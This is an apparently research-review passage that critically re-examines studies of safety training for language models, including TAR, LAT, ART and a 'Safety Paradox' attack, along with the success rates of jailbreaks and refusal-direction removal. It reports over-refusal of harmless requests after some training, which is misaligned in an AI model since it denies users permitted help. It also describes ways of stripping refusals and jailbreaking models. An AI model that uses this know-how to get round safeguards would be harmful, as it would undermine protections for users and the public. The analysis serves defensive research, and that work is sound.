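The 33% can't come from the same search on the same model, because five random variants were enough to reach 52%. It may come from a narrower search or another training run. A later version of the paper still contains both numbers without comment. If 77% is correct, TAR's advantage over the starting model on HarmBench shrinks from 64 points to 20.

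The estimate for BeaverTails also varies between tests. In the main table, removing the refusal direction succeeded on 85% of requests for the starting model and 26% for TAR. In a separate test, with another judge and a different part of the data, the figures were 99% and 83%. TAR reduced the success of this attack in every comparison, but on the large model the reduction ranged from 16 to 64 points.

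Part of that reduction may come from damage to the model. After Kuo and colleagues removed the refusal direction, the TAR model's answers to harmless instructions overlapped less with reference answers (21.6 on a standard measure, down from 28.9). The same edit raised this score for the starting model and for SEAM. A model that writes less coherently also gives less usable harmful answers, and a judge may count it as safer for that reason.

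Kuo and colleagues also developed abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates removing the refusal direction during training and penalises harmful answers that become likely as a result. In the separate test, ART lowered the success rate of that attack from 99% to 65% but left the success rate of a fine-tuning attack at about 77%. TAR lowered the success rate of the fine-tuning attack from 77% to 50%, but reduced the success of refusal-direction removal by less than ART did. Each method gave the most protection against the attack it had simulated. On a small Gemma model, ART also raised the share of harmless instructions refused from 0% to 11%.

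### Tests of the released TAR models

Tamirisa and colleagues published their trained models, so others could test TAR without reproducing the training. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues tested two successive checkpoints of the biosecurity version. They left out the refusal version because its reported benefit was marginal.

Qi and colleagues first repeated three of the original fine-tuning attacks five times each, shuffling the training data differently each time. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on biosecurity questions to about 45%. Those results fell within the range of the new runs, but the best of the five runs exceeded 60% for every attack, close to the model's accuracy before TAR. An attacker can run the same attack five times and keep the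 best result, so an average or a single run overstates the protection.

Tamirisa and colleagues later found that a software library had overridden their random seeds, so their tests had used only data orders that had also occurred in training. After correcting this, they found that the protection was consistent for 500 steps of fine-tuning but varied at 1,000. The revised paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps, while Qi and colleagues cite an earlier claim of up to 5,000.

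The evaluation code also affected the result. The same attacks succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues ran them with a widely used training library instead of the original code, and a small change to the learning-rate schedule had a similar effect. They suspect that TAR works partly by making the first steps of fine-tuning unstable, so that large updates damage the model before it can relearn anything. This instability mostly disappeared under the changed schedule.

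Changing the prompt format exposed a different weakness. The first checkpoint scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions in the benchmark's usual format, which suggested that it had lost the knowledge. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's chat format and had GPT-4o or human readers extract the answers from the free text, accuracy rose above 45%. The knowledge survived because the texts meant to preserve ordinary ability mistakenly included a good deal of biology, so training protected some of what it was supposed to remove.

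With that material removed, the second checkpoint, Lapis Labs' *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-TAR-Bio-v2*, no longer had this weakness. But it often gave nonsensical answers to basic biology questions, such as what microbiology is.

These tests measure knowledge, but a model can keep dangerous knowledge and still refuse to share it. Qi and colleagues therefore also used two other benchmarks to measure how often the models complied with general harmful requests. The table gives averages over five runs.

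| Model | SORRY-Bench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.2% | 4.3% |
| First TAR checkpoint | 58.3% | 29.9% |
| Second TAR checkpoint | 32.2% | 18.8% |

Both checkpoints complied more often than the starting model on both benchmarks. The 95% intervals extend at most 2.3 points on either side and do not overlap with the starting model's. Qi and colleagues suggest that the training may have made the model forget some of its earlier refusal training, much as ordinary fine-tuning can.

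### Why compliance might have risen

A faulty reproduction of TAR could explain the HarmBench result, but not the similar rises in the models that Tamirisa and colleagues trained themselves. Kuo and colleagues used 750 outer steps and between 4 and 16 inner steps, while the original refusal recipe used 100 and 64. They chose the number of inner steps to balance refusals of harmless requests against compliance with harmful ones, so another setting might have given a different HarmBench result. They also started from a newer Llama model and don't mention the extra instruction training at the end. Any of these changes could have weakened the model's refusals.

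The same evidence makes an unlucky training run a poor explanation. Kuo and colleagues report one figure per model and no variation across seeds, which would be a serious weakness if theirs were the only result. But counting the original refusal model and the two biosecurity checkpoints, compliance rose on at least one benchmark for four TAR models from two teams. These models were trained on different data and scored by different judges. The low HarmBench figures for the two smaller models suggest that the rise is common but not inevitable.

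The judge's errors can't easily explain it either. If TAR had left the true rate on HarmBench at 7% and the judge caught every harmful reply, the judge would also have had to flag about 24% of the harmless replies to reach 29%. On AdvBench, the same judge flagged only 4% of all the TAR model's replies. Its error rate could differ this much between test sets if, for instance, HarmBench contains a type of request on which the judge is unreliable. A breakdown by type of request would help to show this, but the paper doesn't include one.

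Damage to the model's abilities is a more plausible part of the explanation. In experiments by Kuo and colleagues, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 68.0% to 47.4% after TAR and to 63.0% after SEAM. Qi and colleagues found that accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 1.5% for the first biosecurity checkpoint and 4.8% for the second, because both often produced nonsense. LLM-GAT, a group that published its own models trained to remove knowledge, reports a conversation score of 0.12 for TAR and 0.78 for the starting model. Training this disruptive could well remove refusals along with other behaviour. But the large TAR model in the comparison with SEAM refused slightly more harmless instructions than before (2.4%, up from 0.1%) and more of the harmful requests from BeaverTails, so the training did not remove refusals generally.

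A simpler explanation may be the design of the loss. TAR rewards refusals only in attacked copies of the model, while SEAM rewards them in the model itself, and only TAR raised compliance with plain requests. If this explanation is right, refusals would survive for requests that resemble the training data and weaken for others. That would fit the difference between BeaverTails and HarmBench if BeaverTails is closer to the training data. None of the work described here tests this directly. A direct test would train TAR with and without SEAM's refusal term, using several seeds for each.

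An easier check would be to measure how often the original TAR refusal checkpoint and Llama-3-8B-Instruct comply with the same plainly worded HarmBench requests. This would separate the effect of TAR itself from that of Kuo and colleagues' reproduction. The checkpoint is public, and the hosting company Featherless offers it as *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-TAR-Refusal*, but neither Kuo and colleagues nor Qi and colleagues report testing it. TAR's inventors reported a doubled ASR, but they measured it with jailbreak prompts.

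## Training models to recognise harm: an experiment in which one vulnerability grew

The TAR models complied with more plain harmful requests, probably because the training had weakened their refusals. Training could also make a model easier to attack without weakening its refusals, by improving another ability that an attacker can use. In *Safety Paradox*, Hoang, Le and colleagues (2026) argue that recognising harmful content is such an ability. After they trained four models to classify harmful content correctly, a new attack succeeded more often on all four, while the models' compliance with direct harmful requests hardly changed.

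An attacker needs only the ability to write prompts, and the attack exploits the model's ability to judge harm. Hoang and colleagues conclude that better safety training in general makes models more vulnerable to it. This claim is much broader than the experiment can support, and it is based mostly on a formula and a correlation.

### Rewards for classifying harm

Hoang and colleagues trained each model on 4,096 pairs of requests and replies from WildGuardTrain, a public dataset in which both harmful and harmless requests come with refusals or compliant replies. The model had to decide whether each reply was harmful. The training used a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes eight answers to each item and the better-rewarded answers become more probable. One version of each model earned a reward for every correct classification. Another received random rewards, intended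 to degrade its ability to recognise harm. Neither version earned a reward for refusing a harmful request.

The classification test consisted of 596 harmful and harmless queries from HarmBench. To measure the attack success rate, the researchers used 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, first directly and then with the attack. A classifier judged the responses. In a separate check, it had agreed with the majority of three human experts on 92% of examples.

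| Model | Rewards | Classification accuracy | ASR, direct requests | ASR, with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None (starting model) | 66.6% | 2.3% | 52.3% |
| | For correct answers | 67.1% | 2.3% | 57.1% |
| | Random | 65.4% | 2.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None (starting model) | 66.5% | 1.2% | 82.8% |
| | For correct answers | 67.0% | 1.5% | 84.6% |
| | Random | 63.3% | 1.3% | 81.5% |
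| Falcon3-7B | None (starting model) | 74.3% | 0.0% | 19.6% |
| | For correct answers | 81.5% | 0.0% | 31.2% |
| | Random | 70.6% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None (starting model) | 79.4% | 2.9% | 81.1% |
| | For correct answers | 81.9% | 2.9% | 90.3% |
| | Random | 71.0% | 1.2% | 24.4% |

With 520 requests and the unpaired standard error, the 95% interval for the rise under attack is 6.4 to 16.8 points for Falcon and 5.0 to 13.4 for Llama. The intervals for the two Qwen models include zero (−1.2 to 10.8 for Qwen3 and −2.7 to 6.3 for Qwen2.5), so those rises could come from the choice of requests.

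The gains in classification are even less certain. Each Qwen model classified about three more of the 596 queries correctly after training, and Llama about 15 more. By the same calculation, only Falcon's gain of 7.2 points is clearly more than noise. Falcon is therefore the only model that clearly became both better at classification and more vulnerable to the attack.

The pattern across the four models is stronger evidence than most of the individual rises. In each model, the attack worked best on the version rewarded for correct answers, less well on the starting model and least well on the version given random rewards. If every order of the three scores were equally likely, all four models would show this order about once in 1,300 times. The training therefore probably had some real effect, though its size in the Qwen models is unknown.

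A change in general ability doesn't explain the pattern, because scores on school mathematics and MMLU moved by less than a point. Better judgement might explain it, but thousands of exercises in judging harm might also make a model more willing to comply with any prompt that resembles one, even if its judgement hasn't improved. That would fit Llama's result, where the ASR rose by 9.2 points after a doubtful gain in accuracy. Training another copy to classify something unrelated to harm, such as the tone of film reviews, would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

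The rewards did not encourage the models to refuse or avoid harmful output, so this was not strictly safety fine-tuning. The experiment counts against the no-loss claim only for training that teaches a model to classify harm without also improving its refusals. Rewarding both accurate classification and refusal might produce a different result.

### The effect of random rewards

The most striking result in the experiment is Llama's fall from 81.1% to 24.4% after training with random rewards. Hoang and colleagues treat this as the clearest demonstration that the attack depends on the model's judgement, and describe degrading that judgement as a way to immunise a model.

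Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so they push the weights in directions that depend on chance. With a different training seed, Llama might have barely changed, like the other three models, whose ASRs fell by only 1.3 to 3.4 points under random rewards. Hoang and colleagues report a single figure for each version, so their results don't show how typical the Llama run was.

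Llama's accuracy after the random rewards is also hard to reconcile with their explanation. It was 71.0%, still higher than that of either Qwen starting model, yet the attack succeeded on those models 52.3% and 82.8% of the time. Poor classification alone therefore can't account for Llama's new resistance. The random rewards may have changed something else about how the model responded to the attack. Its direct ASR also fell from 2.9% to 1.2%, which suggests that the rewards affected more than classification.

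### A formula with two moving parts

The theoretical argument applies Bayes' theorem to a model's classification of its own replies. In this argument, p is the probability that the model gives a harmful reply to a request, TPR is the share of harmful replies that the model would flag as harmful, and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it would wrongly flag. The ratio J = TPR/FPR measures how well the model distinguishes harmful replies from harmless ones.

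Now imagine collecting many of the model's replies and keeping only those it would flag. The proportion of truly harmful replies among them is

B = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)),

which is easier to read as odds:

B/(1 − B) = J × p/(1 − p).

Hoang and colleagues treat B as the attack's success rate. With p fixed, B rises with J and approaches 100% as J grows without limit. They infer that a perfectly aligned model would be maximally exploitable.

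But refusal training is meant to lower p. Suppose a model gives one harmful reply for every 50 safe ones, and J is 50. The odds of a harmful reply under attack are then 50 × 1/50 = 1, so the attack succeeds half the time. If training doubles J to 100, the success rate rises to 67%. If it also halves the odds of a harmful reply without the attack, to one for every 100 safe ones, the success rate returns to 50%. If it cuts those odds to one for every 200, the success rate falls to 33%, and the training has reduced this vulnerability despite sharpening the model's judgement.

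The formula therefore implies that safety training backfires against this attack when J rises by a larger factor than the odds of compliance fall, not that all safety training backfires. The experiment tested training that barely changed the odds of compliance, the case where the formula most clearly predicts that training will backfire.

It is less clear whether the formula describes the attack at all. Falcon complied with none of the 520 direct requests. If p is this direct ASR of zero, the formula gives a success rate of zero for any finite J, yet the attack succeeded on 19.6% of requests. The true p might be slightly above zero. The Wilson interval for 0 out of 520 extends to about 0.7%, but at that value J would have to be about 33 to produce 19.6%.

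The formula might also fit the results if p is the rate with the attack's general text present, rather than the direct ASR. This reading is reasonable, since that text is intended to make the model more compliant and could make the rate much higher. However, the experiment on the four models did not measure that rate. With both p and J unmeasured, suitable values of the two can reproduce almost any success rate, so the results no longer test the formula.

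Hoang and colleagues use classification accuracy in place of J and expect the two to rise together. They often will, but models with the same accuracy can have very different values of J. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, a model that flags 75% of the harmful ones and 25% of the harmless ones is 75% accurate and has a J of 3. A more cautious model that flags 51% and 1% is also 75% accurate, but its J is 51.

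If direct ASR stands for p, the table implies a J of about 400 for Qwen2.5-3B and about 145 for Llama, although Llama classified harm far more accurately. By the same calculation, rewarding Qwen2.5 for correct answers lowered its J to about 350. These estimates are rough because they depend on six to fifteen harmful replies per model, but they don't support the idea that J tracks accuracy.

A more basic problem is that Bayes' theorem describes selecting from replies the model would have given anyway, whereas an attack changes the prompt and therefore the replies. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that the theory motivates their attack but does not uniquely determine it. The formula is best treated as a reason to look for the vulnerability, and the experiment has to show that it exists.

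### Thirty models and several commercial ones

Hoang and colleagues also compared 30 open models from the Llama, Qwen, Falcon, Gemma and Mistral families. Classification accuracy and ASR under the attack had a correlation of 0.80, and the correlation was similarly strong on another set of harmful requests. If the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.62 to 0.90, but models from one developer share data and methods, so the real uncertainty is greater.

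General capability could produce this correlation even if safety training played no part. The models that classified harm poorly and resisted the attack were mostly old or small, such as the Llama 2 family and the smallest Qwen3 model, while those that classified harm well and were vulnerable to the attack were newer and larger. A weak model may fail both to classify harm and to follow an indirect attack because it handles complicated instructions poorly. Comparing models with similar scores on a general test such as MMLU would help to rule this out.

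Llama 2 may also have resisted for reasons unrelated to classification. In tests by Meade and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat withstood optimised triggers that quickly jailbroke most other models, so its refusals seem unusually robust in general.

The four starting models in the training experiment don't show the correlation found across 30 models. Qwen2.5-3B had the lowest accuracy and the highest ASR, while Falcon had the second-highest accuracy and by far the lowest ASR. Four models are too few to overturn the earlier result, but they show how much other differences between models can matter.

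Comparisons of successive commercial models seem at first to offer better evidence. The new attack's success rate rose from 78.7% on OpenAI's GPT-4o to 99.0% on GPT-5 Chat, and from 78.3% on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 93.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Several older attacks became much less effective over the same period. Hoang and colleagues attribute the increase to the newer models' better recognition of harm.

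Most of the OpenAI increase disappears, however, without the general text meant to encourage compliance: GPT-4o's ASR is then 93.7% and GPT-5 Chat's is 98.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ASR falls to 39.0% without that text, and is 82.5% when the text is used alone, with no appeal to the model's judgement. The high figure for Claude is therefore weak evidence that good judgement makes a model vulnerable.

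The average attack success rate across all 12 attacks, including the new one, still fell from about 31% for GPT-4o to about 20% for GPT-5 Chat. These are different models with different training, so the comparison can't show what caused the fall or why the new attack succeeded more often on GPT-5 Chat.

### The AI alignment paradox

The idea that safer behaviour might be easier to reverse predates this attack. West and Aydin (2024) argue in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, an opinion article later published in *Communications of the ACM*, that the better developers align a model with their values, the easier they may make it for others to give it the opposite values. They reason that knowing what is good requires knowing what is bad, and that once training has cleanly separated the two in the model's internal states, an adversary may be able to swap them without disturbing anything else.

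They give three illustrations. An adversary with access to a model's internals can shift its behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations, and a cleaner separation between good and bad behaviour should make that vector more precise. An adversary with access only to prompts can use a jailbreak to bring out the bad behaviour. Someone who can do neither may still train a second model to rewrite the first one's answers so that they express other values.

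West and Aydin report no experiments, and they mostly write that alignment "may" have this effect. Their premise is plausible, though, because a model that behaves well can evidently also recognise bad behaviour. On a multiple-choice test described in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), GPT-5.2 picked the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when asked to identify what a misaligned AI would choose.

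The model's ability to recognise bad answers doesn't show that it is easier to corrupt. The researchers had designed those answers to be obvious, and picking one out on request is harmless. Evidence for the paradox would have to show that a less well-aligned version of the same model is harder to corrupt.

The evidence on manipulating internals is mixed at best. Removing the refusal direction was a successful attack on all 13 chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied, which fits the first illustration. But TAR made the same attack less successful in every comparison by Kuo and colleagues, so safety training can also make a model's internals harder to exploit. The rewriting example is less like jailbreaking, because a second model can change the slant of a political answer but can't recover dangerous instructions from a refusal that doesn't contain them.

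Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, cast doubt on the mechanism. In three chat models from the Llama and Qwen families, they found one direction for harmfulness in the activations at the end of the user's instruction, and another for refusal at the end of the whole input. They then asked the models whether harmless instructions could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from no to yes, but the answer tended to stay no when they pushed along the refusal direction, even though that push makes a model refuse ordinary requests.

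Using these directions, Zhao and colleagues found that certain jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. These attacks disconnect the model's representation of harm from its behaviour rather than inverting that representation, so training the model to recognise harm better would not obviously help an attacker.

### What Wolf and colleagues prove

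For evidence about jailbreaks, West and Aydin rely on Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, who treat a model's distribution over text as a mixture:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Here P₋ generates badly behaved text, P₊ generates well-behaved text, and α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and +1.

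The main theorem requires two assumptions. First, the average score of P₋ must be at or below some negative number γ whatever the prompt. Second, the two components must remain distinguishable, meaning that the log probability of each further sentence drawn from P₋ is on average at least β higher under P₋ than under P₊.

A prompt then acts as evidence about which component is producing the text. Each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies the odds in its favour by roughly e^β, so a long enough prompt outweighs any initial α above zero. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt of about

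(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences brings the model's average score below γ + ε, for any small ε.

This prompt length depends only on the logarithm of α, so making bad behaviour much rarer adds little to it. With β equal to 5, reducing α by a factor of a thousand adds only 1.4 sentences. The theorem is a serious argument against expecting training to make a model immune to every prompt. But it applies equally to the model before training, and at a fixed β it implies that a better-aligned model needs a longer prompt, which is the reverse of the paradox.

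The paradox comes from the further suggestion that reinforcement learning from human feedback lowers α but raises β. Wolf and colleagues estimated β for Llama 2 13B before and after Meta's chat training, using two behaviours, agreeableness and anti-immigration opinions. For both, the estimate was about five times higher after training. They leave the claim that such training makes bad behaviour easier to elicit as "an open conjecture".

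Even if β rises fivefold, the result depends on how far α falls. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives a length of 1.7 sentences for a starting model with β equal to 4 and α equal to 5%. If training raises β to 20 and reduces α to about one in 500 million, the length falls to 1.2 sentences. If α falls to about one in ten trillion, the length is 1.7 again, and any further reduction makes it longer than at the start. As with J and the odds of compliance in *Safety Paradox*, the two changes have opposite effects, and the theory doesn't determine which effect is larger.

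The length is also an upper bound. Shorter prompts may work on either model, so a decrease in the bound after training wouldn't prove that attacks had become easier. Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so the estimates of β rely on a stand-in for P₋, a version of the model that Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned on bad behaviour. They tested expressed attitudes, not compliance with dangerous requests.

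West and Aydin write that this work found both theoretical and empirical evidence of their dilemma, but "suggestive" would be a fairer description. Wolf and colleagues themselves note that pre-trained models take little effort to provoke into bad behaviour. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern for attacks that repeatedly try altered versions of a prompt. The median alteration succeeded about half the time on a base model, while the instruction-tuned version of the same model had a fitted measure of resistance 3.8 times as high. Instruction tuning teaches much besides safety, but in this case the better-behaved model was harder to attack.

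### When better recognition helps

Some methods use recognition of harm as a defence. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) argues that resisting jailbreaks depends partly on noticing when an unfamiliar kind of request hides a familiar risk. On this view, a model that judges harm poorly would be vulnerable to any attack that disguises its purpose, even if it resisted the attack in *Safety Paradox*.

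Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, argue that it is wrong to assume existing training will implicitly teach models to reason about safety. They add an explicit task of classifying harm and use the result to guide the model's replies. They report that this made models more resistant to several jailbreak attacks and made Mistral-7B-Instruct safer than Llama-2-7B-Chat. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, trained models to reason about the safety of each request and also found them more resistant to unfamiliar attacks.

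Unlike the training in *Safety Paradox*, both methods connect the model's judgement to what it does next. They don't refute the experiment, because both predate the new attack. Running that attack on Li and Kim's models would be a good test of whether the connection removes the vulnerability or only protects against older attacks.

Hoang and colleagues provide some evidence that a good sense of harm is not itself the weakness. OpenAI trained its GPT-OSS models to recall and apply safety rules while reasoning. The attack succeeded on 98.7% of requests to GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning switched off, 91.2% at low reasoning effort, 6.9% at medium and 0.2% at high. If a good sense of harm were the weakness, the attack should not have failed more often when the model had more opportunity to use that sense.

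However, reasoning doesn't protect every model. The ASR for Google's Gemma 4 26B fell only from 98.8% to 76.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed above 93% at every setting. For Qwen 3.6 35B, switching reasoning on raised the ASR from 43.5% to 95.2%. The models probably differ because their developers trained them to do different things while reasoning, though the comparison can't establish that.

A developer could also use the model's judgement to check its replies after it has written them. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the internal representation of harmfulness, and it matched or outperformed the classifier Llama Guard 3 8B. Fine-tuning that made a model accept harmful requests barely changed that representation. If the theory in *Safety Paradox* is right, a successful attack produces a reply that the model itself would flag. A separate check of the finished reply should then catch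 most of these attacks, and more of them as the model's judgement improves. Hoang and colleagues list safeguards outside the model among the defences that their study does not fully capture.

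## Latent adversarial training: stronger against some attackers, weaker against one with internal access

Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model to refuse even when researchers disturb its internal activations to make a harmful answer likely. It leaves the model's judgement of harm alone. Four research teams have found that LAT makes most jailbreak prompts less successful, but it protects much less against an attacker who removes the refusal direction. How LAT compares with other methods against that attacker depends on which model the direction came from.

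### How LAT differs from other refusal training

Split a model at one of its layers, so that f turns a request x into activations and g turns those activations into a reply. Let y be a refusal and ℓ a loss that grows as the refusal becomes less probable. Three kinds of safety fine-tuning then minimise different quantities:

- Supervised refusal training minimises ℓ(g(f(x)), y).
- Adversarial training on embeddings minimises ℓ(g(f(x + δ)), y), where δ is a disturbance added to the vectors that represent the request before the first layer.
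- LAT minimises ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), y), so the disturbance comes after the early layers have processed the request.

With either kind of disturbance, training alternates between finding the most damaging δ within a size limit and adjusting the weights so the model refuses despite it. Untargeted LAT uses the δ that makes refusal least probable, whatever the model writes instead, while targeted LAT uses the δ that makes a particular harmful answer most probable.

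Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues proposed the targeted form in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024). They hoped that training in the middle layers would remove more of the mechanisms behind harmful answers, because models represent features more abstractly there than in the input. They write that their results support this idea but don't confirm it.

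### Results against jailbreak prompts

Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed activations at four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They combined LAT with adversarial training on embeddings and refusal training that also penalised harmful answers. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) tested the resulting model in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also compared LAT with other defences on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. The table gives the ASR for each attack. Each team used its own version of refusal training.

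| Test by | Attack | Starting model | Refusal training | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| | Another model rewords the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| | Reply opening supplied | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Yu and colleagues | GCG | 27.1% | 28.3% | 9.1% |
| | Another model rewords the request | 29.9% | 29.1% | 20.7% |
| Xie and colleagues | GCG | 24.0% | 62.0% | 2.0% |
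| | Reply opening supplied | 86.8% | 82.7% | 0.0% |
| | Request disguised as code | 87.1% | 58.8% | 49.2% |

LAT lowered every attack success rate in the table. It helped most against GCG, which needs the model's weights, and against attacks that supply the start of the model's reply. It helped less against people who can only write prompts. Rewording still worked on a fifth of requests in one test, and disguising the request as code worked on about half in another.

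The figures for the trained models in the first test are means over three training seeds, which makes them more reliable than most of the evidence on safety fine-tuning. The judge is less reliable. After reading some of the replies, Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases most of the attacks it counted as successful may have been false positives.

Their Llama 3 results don't show how much LAT itself contributed, because they combined it with two other kinds of training. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated its effect on Qwen2.5-7B in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*. They trained one copy on refusals without any disturbance and another with a targeted disturbance, keeping everything else the same. The undisturbed copy learned the training examples fastest but was considerably easier to jailbreak.

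Chen and colleagues also ran seven attacks on three models before and after targeted LAT. A judge scored the harmfulness of each reply from 0 to 100. The average score across the attacks fell from 29 to 10 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 16 to 7 for Llama-3-8B and from 51 to 13 for Mistral-7B. Every attack scored lower on every model after training, though one that disguises requests as code dropped only about three points on each. These results support the average claim, and none counts against the no-loss claim.

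Plain refusal training, by contrast, provides two counter-examples to the no-loss claim. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, it raised GCG's success rate on Llama 3 from 24% to 62%. The attack covered only 100 requests, but the 95% interval for the increase is still about 25 to 51 percentage points. On Llama-2-7B, the same recipe raised the success rate of attacks that supply the opening of the model's reply from 30.1% to 64.5%.

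The training data may partly explain this result, because Xie and colleagues mixed 2,000 harmful requests with 4,000 ordinary conversations, and fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals by itself. The effect of refusal training also varies with how it is done. It made GCG much less successful in tests by Sheshadri and colleagues but made little difference in tests by Yu and colleagues.

LAT can also make a model refuse too much. On a benchmark of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, Chen and colleagues found that LAT raised Llama-3-8B's refusals from 10% to 38%, and Qwen's from 6% to 22%. Yu and colleagues found no such increase in the released model, which complied with 98.0% of harmless requests on another benchmark, compared with 97.2% for the starting model. The two teams tested different LAT models on different requests, so over-refusal may be avoidable with the right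 training data. Xie and colleagues also report a loss of ability, with accuracy on school mathematics problems falling from 75.4% to 60.4% after LAT.

### Removing the refusal direction from Llama 2

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, tested what happens when the attacker edits the activations instead of the prompt. They compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat. One was the model as Meta released it, with supervised safety training. The other two were trained further, one with adversarial training on embeddings and the other with untargeted LAT at the fourth layer.

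For each version, they computed a refusal direction from 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions, using activations at layer 14 of 32. They then removed that direction from the activations at every layer and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused. They repeated the test using directions from the released model and the LAT model on the other versions. Higher figures in this table mean more resistance.

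| Model attacked | Its own direction removed | Released model's direction removed | LAT model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| With adversarial training on embeddings | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| With LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT made the model more robust to directions from other models but more vulnerable to its own. Both findings fit the table. When the attacker removes the same direction from all three models, the LAT model refuses most often, whether that direction comes from the released model or the LAT model. It refuses least often when the attacker removes each model's own direction, because the LAT model's direction is the most effective and is then removed only from the LAT model.

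However, an attacker can use a direction computed from another model. With the most effective direction in the table for each target, refusals fall to 10.8% for the released model, 13.7% after adversarial training on embeddings and 16.9% after LAT. By this measure, LAT gave the most resistance. Its advantage over the released model has a 95% interval of about 2 to 10 points, but its advantage over adversarial training on embeddings could be due to chance. To compute the direction, the attacker would need a LAT version of the target, which anyone with the released weights could train.

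The 38.1% for adversarial training on embeddings therefore overstates the model's resistance. An attacker could reduce it to 24.0% just by using the direction from Meta's public model. The training seems to have made the model's own direction a poor guide to how it refuses, which hinders only attackers who rely on that direction.

Abbas and colleagues also write that LAT performed "notably worse" than the released model when each was attacked with its own direction. The difference is 3.5 points, with an interval from about −1 to 8, so there may be no real difference. In that comparison, LAT is clearly worse only than adversarial training on embeddings. The study is therefore not a convincing counter-example to the no-loss claim, though it shows how easily the ranking of methods can change with the attacker's choice of direction.

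The study by Abbas and colleagues covers one 7-billion-weight model from 2023 and reports one training run per method, so another training seed might change how the methods rank. They counted only refusals, so we don't know how many of the other replies were harmful, and they didn't test jailbreak prompts. Someone who can only send prompts can't remove a direction, so the results are no evidence about the risk from ordinary users of a chat service.

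### Why LAT's direction might work so well

Abbas and colleagues had expected LAT to spread refusal over more directions and make it harder to remove. To check, they took the difference in activations for each pair of harmful and harmless instructions and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which these differences are largest. If σᵢ is the size of component i, its share of the variance is

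σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

In the LAT model, the first two components accounted for about 75% of the variance, compared with 54% in the released model and 49% after adversarial training on embeddings. Abbas and colleagues suggest that a single direction can capture refusal better when the variance is this concentrated.

Most of the increase came from the second component, though, whose share rose from about 5% to 20%, while the first component's rose only from 49% to 54%. The attack removes one direction, and the study doesn't test whether a larger second component makes that direction more effective, so the 75% figure explains less about the attack than it seems to.

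Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, gives some independent support for a link between concentration and vulnerability. He measured concentration by the stable rank, which is the reciprocal of the largest component's share of the total variance. The figures from Abbas and colleagues give stable ranks of about 2.3 after adversarial training on embeddings, 2.0 for the released model and 1.8 after LAT. Ranking the models by how often they refused after losing their own refusal direction gives the same order, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

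Labunets attributes low stable rank partly to training refusals that all start the same way. If f is the share of refusals that start with the most common first token, the stable rank of the first-token targets is 1/f. It is 1 when every refusal starts with the same token and 10 when refusals are split evenly among ten first tokens. In experiments on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, training on more varied openings was associated with a higher stable rank and made removing the refusal direction less effective. Varying the openings would be easy to add to LAT, but Labunets did not test the combination.

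### Later tests on Llama 3

Yu and colleagues and Xie and colleagues also removed the refusal direction from Llama-3-8B models. Their tests are only partial replications, because the LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues released combines targeted LAT with other training. The two teams removed the direction in slightly different ways, so their rates are not comparable with each other.

Yu and colleagues report an ASR of 53.3% for the starting model, 50.8% after refusal training, 45.0% after LAT and 36.5% after adversarial training on embeddings. LAT again protected less than adversarial training on embeddings, but this time it did slightly better than the starting model. Xie and colleagues found that LAT barely changed the rate, from 92.5% to 91.0%, while refusal training lowered it to 83.5%. On Llama 3, then, LAT, unlike TAR, gave little protection against this manipulation, but it did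 not make the manipulation easier.

Neither team tried the LAT model's direction on other models, so their results neither support nor contradict the finding that it transfers unusually well. Xie and colleagues did test directions from the starting models, and found that the choice of direction can make a large difference. On Llama-2-7B after refusal training, the starting model's direction gave an ASR of 20.7%, while the trained model's own direction gave 73.3%. The gap was much smaller for the LAT version of Llama 3, at 87.5% with the starting model's direction and 91.0% with its own.

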